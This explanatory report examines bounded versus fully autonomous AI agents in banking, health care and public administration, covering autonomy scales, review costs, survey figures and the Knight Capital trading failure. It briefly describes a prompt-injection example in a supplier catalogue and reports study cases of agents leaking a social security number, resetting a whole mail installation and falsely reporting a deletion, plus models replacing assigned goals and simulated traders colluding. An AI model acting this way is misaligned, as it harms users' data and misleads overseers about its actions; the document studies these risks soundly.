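# Bounded and fully autonomous AI agents in regulated sectors, and the infrastructure agents share across organisations

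## What is a bounded agent, and what is a fully autonomous one?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. An agent built on the same model as a chatbot can book a flight, change a record or send a payment itself, rather than leaving that to the user. Banks, hospitals and public bodies are giving agents such work, and much of the argument about it is over how much an agent should do before a person checks.

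A bounded agent may act alone only within limits that someone set in advance and that something outside the agent enforces. A fully autonomous agent chooses and takes consequential actions without approval or preset limits. The terms have these meanings below, but writers on the subject use "fully autonomous" in several incompatible senses, which causes some of their disagreement.

### How an agent acts

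The word "agent" has no standard definition, though the definitions in use differ more in emphasis than in the technology they describe. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the inconsistency back to the 1970s and compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's stresses tasks done independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses a language model that directs its own steps and its own use of tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems that can decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

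An agent is built around a language model. Singapore's official guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists what developers add to the model: instructions that set the agent's role, a memory, planning, tools, and protocols, which are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other. A tool is a function in other software that the model can call. To call one, the model outputs the tool's name and the details it needs, such as a product code and a quantity. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. Because the model can only request an action, such as a bank payment, the software that receives the request can refuse it. This is harder to arrange for a "computer use" agent, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser, because it can do anything a person could do at that machine.

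In an invented example, a hospital's purchasing agent monitors the stock of surgical gloves. When stock runs low, the agent asks a medical distributor's agent for a quote, places a €6,000 order, and instructs the agent of the hospital's bank to pay. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Here the principals are the hospital, the distributor and the bank. The hospital's managers want their agent to buy only from approved suppliers and spend no more than €10,000 per order. If these limits appear only in the agent's instructions, they depend on the model following them. The agent is bounded if the purchasing system rejects any order above €10,000 and the bank rejects any payment to an account that isn't an approved supplier's.

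### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person's involvement. Agency is what the agent can perceive and change, given its tools and data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day with nobody watching. It has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction, calling agency "action-space", but adds that autonomy also depends on an agent's instructions, because an agent following a detailed procedure decides less than one told to use its judgement.

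Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role that remains for the user.

| Autonomy level | User's role | How the work runs | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A buyer asks for a price comparison, then places the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take over | Buyer and agent draft the order together |
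| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and executes, and asks the user for preferences and direction | The agent asks which gloves the surgeons prefer, then orders |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and for sign-off on consequential actions | The buyer confirms the payment |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else | The agent orders and pays; the buyer reads the log |

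The levels describe a design choice, and a very capable agent can sit at level 1. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ExxonMobil, which scores what a system can do separately from what it may do. One system repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do the whole job from a stated goal, but a person supervises it because a bad repair can corrupt the data systems downstream. The other only advises engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The company's own engineers wrote both accounts, which give reasons for the chosen levels but no error rates at any level.

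Commercial products spread across the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 prominent agents on it as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents and without testing the agents. It put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms were at 1 or 2 while a customer was designing a workflow, and often at 3 to 5 once the workflow was running and a new email or changed record could trigger it with no person involved. ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4. The level depends on the set-up and the task, so a product's name alone gives little indication of it.

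The scale can mislead about human oversight when organisations deal with each other through agents. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the request, which may be another agent. When the hospital's agent asks the distributor's agent for a quote, the hospital's agent becomes the user. The distributor's agent could then pause for approval at every important step, which would put it at level 4, and get every approval from the hospital's agent without any person being involved. A hospital that wants to know how much human oversight it has should therefore count the people who give approvals.

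*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) sets out a matching scale for agency. Safin and Balta work at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, and wrote with public bodies in mind.

| Agency level | What the agent can reach | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the text that someone supplies | Summarises a contract that a buyer pasted in |
| 2 | Safe local tools, with no access to external systems | Checks a draft order for missing fields |
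| 3 | External sources, read-only | Searches distributors' catalogues |
| 4 | Changes that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts and pending records | Enters a pending order |
| 5 | Committed changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final filings | Pays the distributor |

On this scale, an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorised it. A payment is equally hard to recall whether the finance director approved it or nobody saw it.

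Safin and Balta mark four positions on a map with autonomy on one axis and agency on the other. When both are low, a person pastes text in and carries out the answer by hand, which is safe but saves little work. High agency with low autonomy gives what they call a supertool. The buyer triggers each step and the agent executes it, even if it is irreversible. An autonomous monitor has high autonomy and low agency. It might scan price lists and product recalls day and night and post briefings to a dashboard, but it has read-only access to systems of record. When both are high, an agent carries out an entire procurement and commits records at every step, while a person watches and may intervene but does not approve any of the steps.

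Safin and Balta judge the supertool and the monitor workable even under strict compliance rules, and say the agent that commits records on its own faces the highest barrier. They argue that autonomy removes chances for a person to catch mistakes, so an agent that works alone needs to be limited to what it can do reliably. This links the two dimensions in practice, although they are defined separately. The curves they draw to show the link are not based on measurements, and one of their own examples is fairly close to the difficult corner. In that example, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department, and a person checks first only if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. They count the email as reversible because its recipient can notice a mistake. That seems fair if the misdirected document is a receipt, but rather generous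 if it is a medical file.

The monitor can do harm even though it changes nothing itself. Zheng and colleagues point out that bad advice from an advisory system can make people's decisions worse. If a dashboard misses a recall, for example, faulty stock stays on the shelf.

### Rival meanings of "fully autonomous"

The best-known case against full autonomy is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the AI company Hugging Face. It defines these agents narrowly, as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Feng and colleagues use the term for their level 5 agent, which a person can only watch or switch off. Safin and Balta adapted their top level from Feng and colleagues' level 5, but let the person intervene. At Zheng and colleagues' top level, which they nickname "mind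 off", people write policies and boundaries beforehand, and the agent acts within them without routine intervention.

Three versions of the purchasing agent show how far apart these definitions are.

- **Fixed tools, a cap and no approvals.** The agent orders and pays through tools the hospital chose. The purchasing system blocks anything over €10,000, and the buyer has a log and an off-switch. On Feng and colleagues' scale this is full autonomy. For Mitchell and colleagues it is a "multi-step agent", one level short, because people determined which functions exist. It is also a bounded agent.
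- **Self-written code, with approval.** The agent writes its own scripts to compare prices, and a buyer approves each script before it runs. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 4 or lower. The prose definition in Mitchell and colleagues' paper seems to exclude it too, since the buyer's approval is a constraint. Their table of levels is looser and gives the top level to any agent whose model creates and executes new code.
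- **Self-written code, no cap and no approvals.** The agent builds its own connections to any supplier or bank and pays what it likes. Mitchell and colleagues and Feng and colleagues would both call this fully autonomous. It falls off Zheng and colleagues' scale altogether, because even their highest level presumes boundaries that someone authorised.

A ban on fully autonomous agents would cover different systems depending on whose definition it adopts. Under Mitchell and colleagues' prose definition, it would prohibit the third agent but allow the first. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, it would also cover ordinary business software. Staufer and colleagues rate HubSpot's Breeze agents, which mostly work inside a customer's own databases, at level 5 when a data change triggers them. Breeze is also one of four agents in the index with no documented way to stop them, so, going by the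 documentation, its users have less control than level 5 assumes. A ban based on the looser table in Mitchell and colleagues would cover coding assistants that write and run programs, including those that ask for confirmation before each command.

The papers cite one another despite this difference. Feng and colleagues list the argument that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents among the concerns about autonomy, but don't note that "fully autonomous" has a different meaning there. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for tasks where a person's intervention would make the result worse.

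Even if people agreed on definitions, they would still disagree about whether an agent should make a payment or refuse a benefit on its own, within reliably enforced limits. Mitchell and colleagues hold that risk grows with every step up the scale, as people cede more control, and that claim also applies to the capped purchasing agent.

### What makes a sector regulated

That question matters more in banking, health care and public administration because they share four features. Organisations or professionals need a licence to do the work or, if they are public bodies, a legal power. They owe customers, patients or citizens duties beyond the terms of a contract. Inspectors, auditors or courts can demand to see their records. Named individuals, such as a chief pharmacist or a bank's compliance officer, are accountable for what happens.

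An AI agent cannot hold a licence or be the named person. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities. Somebody at the hospital therefore has to be responsible for the glove order. The difficulty, according to Safin and Balta, is that the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker becomes longer and more opaque as an agent acts more independently. An auditor who asks why the hospital chose this distributor needs to be able to trace the decision back to a person.

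### Identity, permissions and shared infrastructure

Computer security already has names for most of the links. An agent's identity is the data that distinguishes it from other agents and from people. Authentication is the proof of that identity, for example when the bank's agent checks that a payment request comes from the hospital's agent. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as pay listed suppliers up to €10,000. The usual rule is least privilege, which means an agent holds only the permissions its current task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply this rule to an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. Logs record what the agent did, the data it used and the result.

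Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. For example, a line in a distributor's catalogue might tell the purchasing agent to send its payment to a different account. The bank would catch this if it checked the payment against a list of permitted accounts, but authentication alone does not, because the request comes from the genuine agent.

Booth and colleagues limit their planned project to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The hospital and the distributor are each dealing with an external agent when they deal with the other's agent.

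Chan and colleagues address that wider setting with the concept of agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. The term excludes what an agent needs just to run, such as memory and cloud computing. Some of this infrastructure can serve a single organisation; shared agent infrastructure is the part that several organisations use to identify, limit, record and correct agents' actions. Chan and colleagues compare training a model to behave well to training drivers, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. Good drivers still need traffic lights because they meet strangers at junctions. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a public authority usually owns the road, but nobody owns the setting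 in which the hospital, the distributor and the bank interact.

Chan and colleagues give this infrastructure three functions. Attribution links an action to the agent that took it and to the person or organisation responsible for it, so that the distributor knows whose order it is filling. Interaction covers ways to shape how agents deal with each other and with everyone else, such as common message formats, separate channels for agent traffic, and layers through which a person can step in. Response deals with what goes wrong. If the hospital's agent orders 6,000 boxes of gloves when the wards need 600, someone must be able to report the error, cancel the shipment and recover the money.

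Some of these pieces depend on other organisations more than others. Chan and colleagues observe that oversight layers and ways to undo actions are immediately useful even if few others adopt them, while identifiers and message formats are useful only when the other side recognises them. The hospital can put a spending check in front of its own agent without asking anyone. But the distributor must agree to read the hospital's credentials, the data the hospital's agent presents to prove its identity or permissions, before the distributor's agent will accept them.

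## Why limit agents in regulated sectors, and why not?

The hospital can cap its purchasing agent's spending without anyone else's agreement, but it has to decide how low to set the cap and whether a buyer should approve orders below it. Tight limits prevent some losses, but they also use staff time the hospital hoped to save and delay work that someone is waiting for.

### Giving up control

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises as people cede more control to agents, because the models inside agents make mistakes at every level of autonomy and each increase in autonomy removes a point where a person could catch a mistake before it spreads. They conclude that people should never cede all control.

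Accuracy best shows how autonomy can add risk. A model that misreads a pack size gives a buyer one wrong answer, which the buyer may notice. An agent that makes the same mistake may order 100 times too many gloves, book storage for them and pay the invoice, because every later step relies on the first. Accuracy is one of 14 values that Mitchell and colleagues examine. They judge that autonomy adds risk for privacy, safety and security, while for efficiency and assistance they see benefits growing alongside the risks. They worked from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles rather than counts of errors, so their analysis explains how risk could rise but does not estimate by how much.

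The best objection to limiting agents is that supporters of limits compare an agent with a more closely supervised version of itself, but a hospital may be comparing it with a tired buyer at the end of a shift. Mitchell and colleagues concede part of this. They note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect an agent, although language models can treat similar cases differently for other reasons.

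They close with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The episode is good evidence for independent checks, but the people needed a second system to consult. A person who sees only the agent's own account of an order is in a weaker position, because they have nothing to compare it with.

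Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define fully autonomous AI differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. They add that a system may replace its assigned goal, and cite experiments in which leading models did so. They also argue that models pick up bias and deception from human data, and that these may stay hidden until after deployment. One objection is that a human buyer can be biased or deceitful too.

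Adewumi and colleagues also reject any time limit on their position, so they would hold it even as models improve. Whether they are right depends on why the agent is restricted. A hospital that restricts its agent because the agent makes too many mistakes should relax the restriction as mistakes become rarer. If the hospital worries that the agent might pursue a different goal, greater ability increases the risk, and a good record on routine orders offers little reassurance.

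### An agent cannot be punished

Rees Davies and Perriment (2026), two lawyers in Bermuda, argue that regulation assumes people change their conduct because they foresee consequences. An agent has no money, liberty or reputation to lose, so the threat of a penalty cannot restrain it. They conclude that someone has to set limits on the agent beforehand.

Technical limits cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, whereas an employee can respond to others. In one example, an employee at a payments company has a new customer whose paperwork is perfect but whose answers don't quite match it. No procedure tells the employee to stop, but they stop anyway, out of concern for the business, the customer and their own professional position.

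They cite *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study in which researchers from Harvard, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and control of computers. One agent refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded an email that contained it. Another had no tool for deleting an email, so it reset its owner's entire mail installation. It reported that the message was gone, although a copy remained on the provider's server. The researchers were trying to cause trouble and the agents had unrestricted access to their systems, so the study shows what can happen without outside limits rather than how often a bounded agent fails.

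The objection is that the law deters the firms and managers who use machines, rather than the machines themselves, and can still do so with agents. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK finance, said the regulator would apply existing rules that hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that four UK regulators, including the FCA, stated jointly in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The same article describes a speech in which Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that neither delegation nor the risk that a delegate's aims differ from the principal's is new.

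That reply works for the choice of controls, because a manager who fears a fine will pay for better ones. But the manager's fear doesn't affect what an agent does overnight when it meets an odd answer that no rule covers. Rees Davies and Perriment's remedy is for agents to carry an equivalent of a corporate card, with a spending limit, permitted categories, an expiry date and a named holder, that other organisations' systems can verify. This supports using bounded agents, but gives no reason to keep agents away from payments altogether.

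### Decisions that need reasons

A licensed firm has to answer for its decisions, under rules that the next section describes. To do that, it must be able to give reasons that someone else can check. If nobody can work out why an agent refused a loan, the firm cannot answer for the refusal, so the agent should not have decided alone.

Limiting an agent's autonomy doesn't make its decisions easier to explain, because the difficulty comes from the model being opaque. A loan officer who approves an unexplained recommendation can't explain it either. Firms already rely heavily on systems they understand poorly. In the 2026 survey of UK finance by the Bank of England and the FCA, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's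 2026 Survey* (2026).

Some banks and insurers would rather be required to show that their AI produces good results than to explain how it works. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants thought tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable for complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms have an interest in which requirement applies. Their proposal also leaves a gap, because testing can show that a bank's refusals are accurate on average, but a refused applicant wants to know about their own refusal.

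### Actions that nobody can undo

Checking an action afterwards helps only if the action can be reversed. Paying a fraudster, giving a dose of medicine and disclosing a patient's file are all hard or impossible to reverse. Advocates of human approval therefore argue that a person should authorise such actions before an agent takes them.

But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a bank's agent spots a theft in progress but must ask before freezing the account, the money may be gone by the time anyone replies. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the technology trade body techUK, lists real-time fraud detection by agents among systems already in operation. A bank can lift a mistaken freeze in minutes but may never recover a mistaken transfer, so it makes sense to let an agent freeze accounts alone but require a check before it transfers money. That check can be automated, since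 a list of permitted accounts can stop many wrong payments without delay.

### Agents that act alike

A bank can check every agent it owns and still be harmed by the combined behaviour of everyone's agents. Many firms depend on the same few suppliers. The three largest providers of model access make up 54% of reported relationships with such providers, according to Lewis Silkin's account of the UK survey. Agents with similar models and data may react to news in the same way. If they all sell at once, they could turn a fall in prices into a crash, because a market can absorb one firm's sales more easily than everyone's. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned of such amplification in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. Anna Nordstrom of the New York Fed raised a similar concern about traders who rely on the same data and models, in Bloomberg's *AI and 24-Hour Trading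 Test Rules Governing Currency Markets* (2026).

Agents can end up acting alike for several reasons. Two agents built on the same model may independently reach the same judgement. Agents built on quite different models could still herd, which Lee (2026) defines as traders disregarding their own information and following the market. Agents may also come to collude without exchanging messages. In a Wharton study, simulated trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices just by responding to one another's moves, according to a Financial Times report retold in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A wider choice of models would help reduce shared judgements but do less to prevent herding or collusion.

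Agents can cause harm without malfunctioning. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that legitimate agents acting for retail customers could accelerate bank runs, as reported in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Suppose 200,000 customers each let an agent move up to £5,000 to a safer bank. If all the agents react to one rumour, up to £1 billion could leave within minutes, even though every agent stayed within its limit and acted sensibly for its customer. Asking each customer to confirm would slow the outflow even if they all said yes, so human approval is useful here regardless of how well people judge the transfer.

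There is still little evidence that agents using language models move together, and some evidence suggests the opposite. According to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*, European Central Bank researchers compared these agents in simulated markets with agents that learn by trial and reward, and found the language-model agents less coordinated but more unpredictable. That weakens the argument about simultaneous selling but raises a separate worry about unpredictability. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) should provide more evidence. Several central banks are building a simulated market for the project to compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones that use language models, and to learn which conditions make their decisions converge. The work was still under way in November 2026.

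Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger to the whole financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern the agents. On this view, a market in which many different agents trade through separate systems should be safer than one in which equally intelligent agents share a model and execute instantly. Gong presents this as a framework and does not test it in full.

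If the framework is roughly right, a bank's approval rule for its own agents can do little about market-wide trouble. Breeden suggests considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. These would also limit agents, but a market operator or regulator has to impose them.

### The case for more autonomy

Every required approval takes time. In PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs Taktile, which sells AI decision software to banks, gives the example of a small business that gets a loan decision in five minutes rather than 14 days. He also says insurers could assess some claims in hours rather than months. Wehmeyer has a product to sell, and a fast decision can be a bad one. Still, the delay he describes harms a business with wages to pay, and error rates don't measure that harm.

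Cost affects who gets a service. If an adviser must spend half an hour on each decision, a bank will offer advice mainly to customers wealthy enough to cover the cost of that time. The FCA's Mills Review, as quoted by PYMNTS, suggests that agents managing money "within agreed limits" could help with low rates of switching, gaps in advice and poor outcomes for people with less financial skill. An agent can also work at night and over holiday weekends, when a hospital's wards may run out of gloves while its buyers are at home.

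People also cannot review actions as fast as an agent takes them. An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day would need 125 reviewers working eight hours each if every check took three minutes. The hospital could hire them, but it would then have little reason to use the agent. Breeden told fellow central bankers that firms probably cannot count on having a person check everything their agents do. That carries more weight from an official responsible for financial stability than it would from a vendor.

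Capability keeps growing as well. Breeden notes that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and may now be growing faster still. In 2025, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements asked ChatGPT's reasoning model to manage a bank's cash through a simulated day of payments and sudden shortages. Finextra's *AI agents ace cash management tasks* reports that the model reproduced key cash-management tasks without specialised training, though a simulation leaves out some of what makes the job hard, such as a counterparty who lies. A limit that suited the models of 2025 may be needlessly tight for those of late 2026.

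Few people defend full autonomy without qualification. Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that AI should become fully autonomous, and Riesen, who made a moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Mitchell and colleagues mention researchers who hope to use fully autonomous systems to learn about human intelligence or offset human irrationality. These arguments are about science and war, and are of little use to a hospital or a bank. People who want more autonomy in finance mostly want agents to do more within limits.

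That suggests there are options between approving everything and approving nothing, and several people close to the industry agree. The roundtable participants who questioned the human in the loop asked for guardrails instead. Gong expects bounded autonomy in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and constrained execution tools. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the blog of Bank of England staff, proposes giving agents access to tools in a way that can be controlled and revoked, and scaling back the controls if the fears prove overstated. The advantage of this proposal is that it can be adopted before people agree on whether the fears are justified, but it requires that somebody can withdraw the access in time.

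### When the person also makes mistakes

Giving an agent more autonomy can raise or lower risk, depending on the arrangement it replaces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers get 1% of orders wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong. Replacing the buyers with an unsupervised agent halves the errors, although autonomy goes from none to full. But if a buyer reviews each of the agent's orders and catches 60% of the errors, only 0.2% of orders are wrong, and removing the reviewer would more than double the errors.

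Both comparisons are correct. The first matters when the hospital is deciding whether to automate, and the second when it is deciding whether to keep a reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues' claim holds for the second decision as long as the review does more good than harm, which is not certain. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 0.4% of the orders that were right, the final error rate is about 0.6%, slightly higher than the agent's rate alone. A later section covers how well reviewers do in practice.

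Counting errors also leaves out how large they are and how fast they happen. A buyer who misreads a catalogue places one bad order and may notice the mistake on delivery, but an agent can repeat it for every ward in a single morning. Rusu similarly told Reuters that agents bring new risks mainly because they can do things "at pace". That speed helps the loan applicant, but it also leaves less time to stop a mistake.

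### What a review is worth

A simple rule helps to decide which actions a person should review. Review pays when

cost of review < error rate × share of errors caught × loss from an error.

If 0.5% of orders contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of errors and each error costs €4,000, a review saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × €4,000 = €12. If an error costs only €500, a review saves €1.50. A buyer who earns €40 an hour and spends three minutes on each order costs €2 per review. The buyer should therefore review orders where an error would cost €4,000, but not those where it would cost €500.

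The average order value can be a misleading basis for deciding which orders to review. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a month, and an error loses the full value of the order. Most of the orders are small, but larger ones raise the average to €4,000. That average seems to justify reviewing every order, even though an error in most of them would lose much less.

| Orders | Number | Value of each order | Worth of one review | Net gain from reviewing the whole group |
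|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | €500 | €1.50 | −€300 |
| Large | 400 | €9,250 | €27.75 | €10,300 |
| All | 1,000 | €4,000 on average | €12 on average | €10,000 |

The hospital does best if the agent may spend up to €500 alone and a buyer reviews anything larger. That saves 30 hours of checking a month and leaves the hospital €300 better off than if it reviewed everything.

The purchasing system has to enforce the €500 cap, because the agent may mistakenly order far more than it intended. If it means to order €500 of gloves but adds a zero, the system sends the €5,000 order to a human buyer. The hospital also needs a limit on total spending, since 100 wrong orders of €500 cost as much as one of €50,000.

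The same rule shows why growing capability matters. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.05%, reviewing a large order is worth about €2.78, barely more than the review costs. A hospital that fully accepted the rule would then be close to dropping its reviews. The hospital should hesitate in three situations.

The expected loss from rare disasters is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a hospital's agent has placed 100,000 orders and never leaked patient records. A standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, puts the highest plausible leak rate at 3 in 100,000 orders. If a leak would cost €50 million, the expected loss per order could be anything from almost nothing to €1,500, which is too wide a range to be useful. If the hospital removes the agent's access to patient records, the agent cannot leak them, and nobody has to estimate the risk.

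Errors that occur together can do far more damage than scattered ones, even when their average cost is the same. At a 0.5% error rate, 1,000 monthly payments of €4,000 produce an average of five errors and a loss of €20,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 15 in a month is below one in 10,000. If they all come from a faulty update that has a 0.5% chance of arriving in any month and ruins every payment when it does, the average is still five errors a month, but roughly one month in 200 brings a loss of €4 million. Checking a small daily sample would expose that fault quickly, so the hospital might sensibly sample some orders even where reviewing every one is not worthwhile.

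The rule also goes wrong when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a bank's error costs a customer €4,000, of which the bank expects to pay back only €500. The bank then skips a €2 review because it values the review at only €1.50, although the customer would value it at €12. Rules on who pays for agents' mistakes, which a later section covers, can close this gap when the loss is financial. They help less when someone has lost a home because a public body's agent stopped their benefits.

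### How much autonomy firms grant

Regulated firms use agents widely but rarely let them take major decisions alone. The newest survey from a regulator or central bank is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, which the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The findings on agents come from 105 firms that answered the full survey, and Legal 500 cautions that these findings describe those firms, not the whole sector.

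Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. A firm can appear in several groups. Business Quarter interprets the 80% as the share of firms whose agents support human decisions, while Legal 500 and Lewis Silkin interpret it as the share with any agents at all. On either reading, agents that act within limits are common, and very few firms have agents with broad autonomy. The 2% figure in the 2024 survey was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, so the two figures do not form a trend.

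Firms are most cautious about letting agents move money. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to the report retold by 凤凰网. Breeden likewise finds that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but says this could change quickly.

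The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between these figures and the 2% above. An agent that files a document without asking has some autonomy, and one that acts within defined restrictions could count as autonomous in one survey and bounded in another. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption cautiously because there is no clear definition. Any adoption figure should therefore come with a description of what the agents may do alone.

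Lewis Silkin reports that human approval and checks before deployment were common in the UK survey, while continuous monitoring and periodic review were much less so. This is a problem for firms that want fewer approvals and more monitoring, because many would be giving up a control they have for one they have not yet built.

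## What do financial rules require of firms that use agents?

Financial regulators dealt with software that acts alone long before banks used language models. Trading programs send orders to exchanges without a person approving each one, and the US rule on their market access requires them to work much like bounded agents. Firms that use agents must also meet general duties that apply whether a person or a machine does the work. Supervisors' guidance covers agents too, but supervisors cannot enforce it as law.

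### Limits on automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones.

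The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". It may use a written contract to hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the end investor better, but the first broker stays responsible. The first broker must also keep a written description of its controls, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them annually.

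Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lacked such limits on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to the firm's order router, a program that split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the old code.

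In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on some old code. When customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code started up and kept sending orders, because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

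Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but nothing connected the cap to the router. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that average pace, the account would have passed its cap in the first second, too soon for a human approver to react but not for an automatic check.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions grow on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

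The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to install limits. The SEC also found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, so the required limits were missing for over a year even though the rule was binding and fairly precise. In its reviews, Knight had mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended, rather than considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

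Knight's router followed fixed code, unlike a language model, but the case is still good evidence for external limits because a working cap would have stopped the orders whatever had caused them. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms still failing in this area because they relied on suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue set their financial limits.

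### Reasons for refusing credit

A cap works when the harm is a quantity, such as too many shares or too large a payment, but it does little for someone whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan. US law addresses that problem by requiring lenders to explain refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and, with Regulation B, which implements it, entitles refused applicants to the specific main reasons. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) quotes Regulation B's requirement that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

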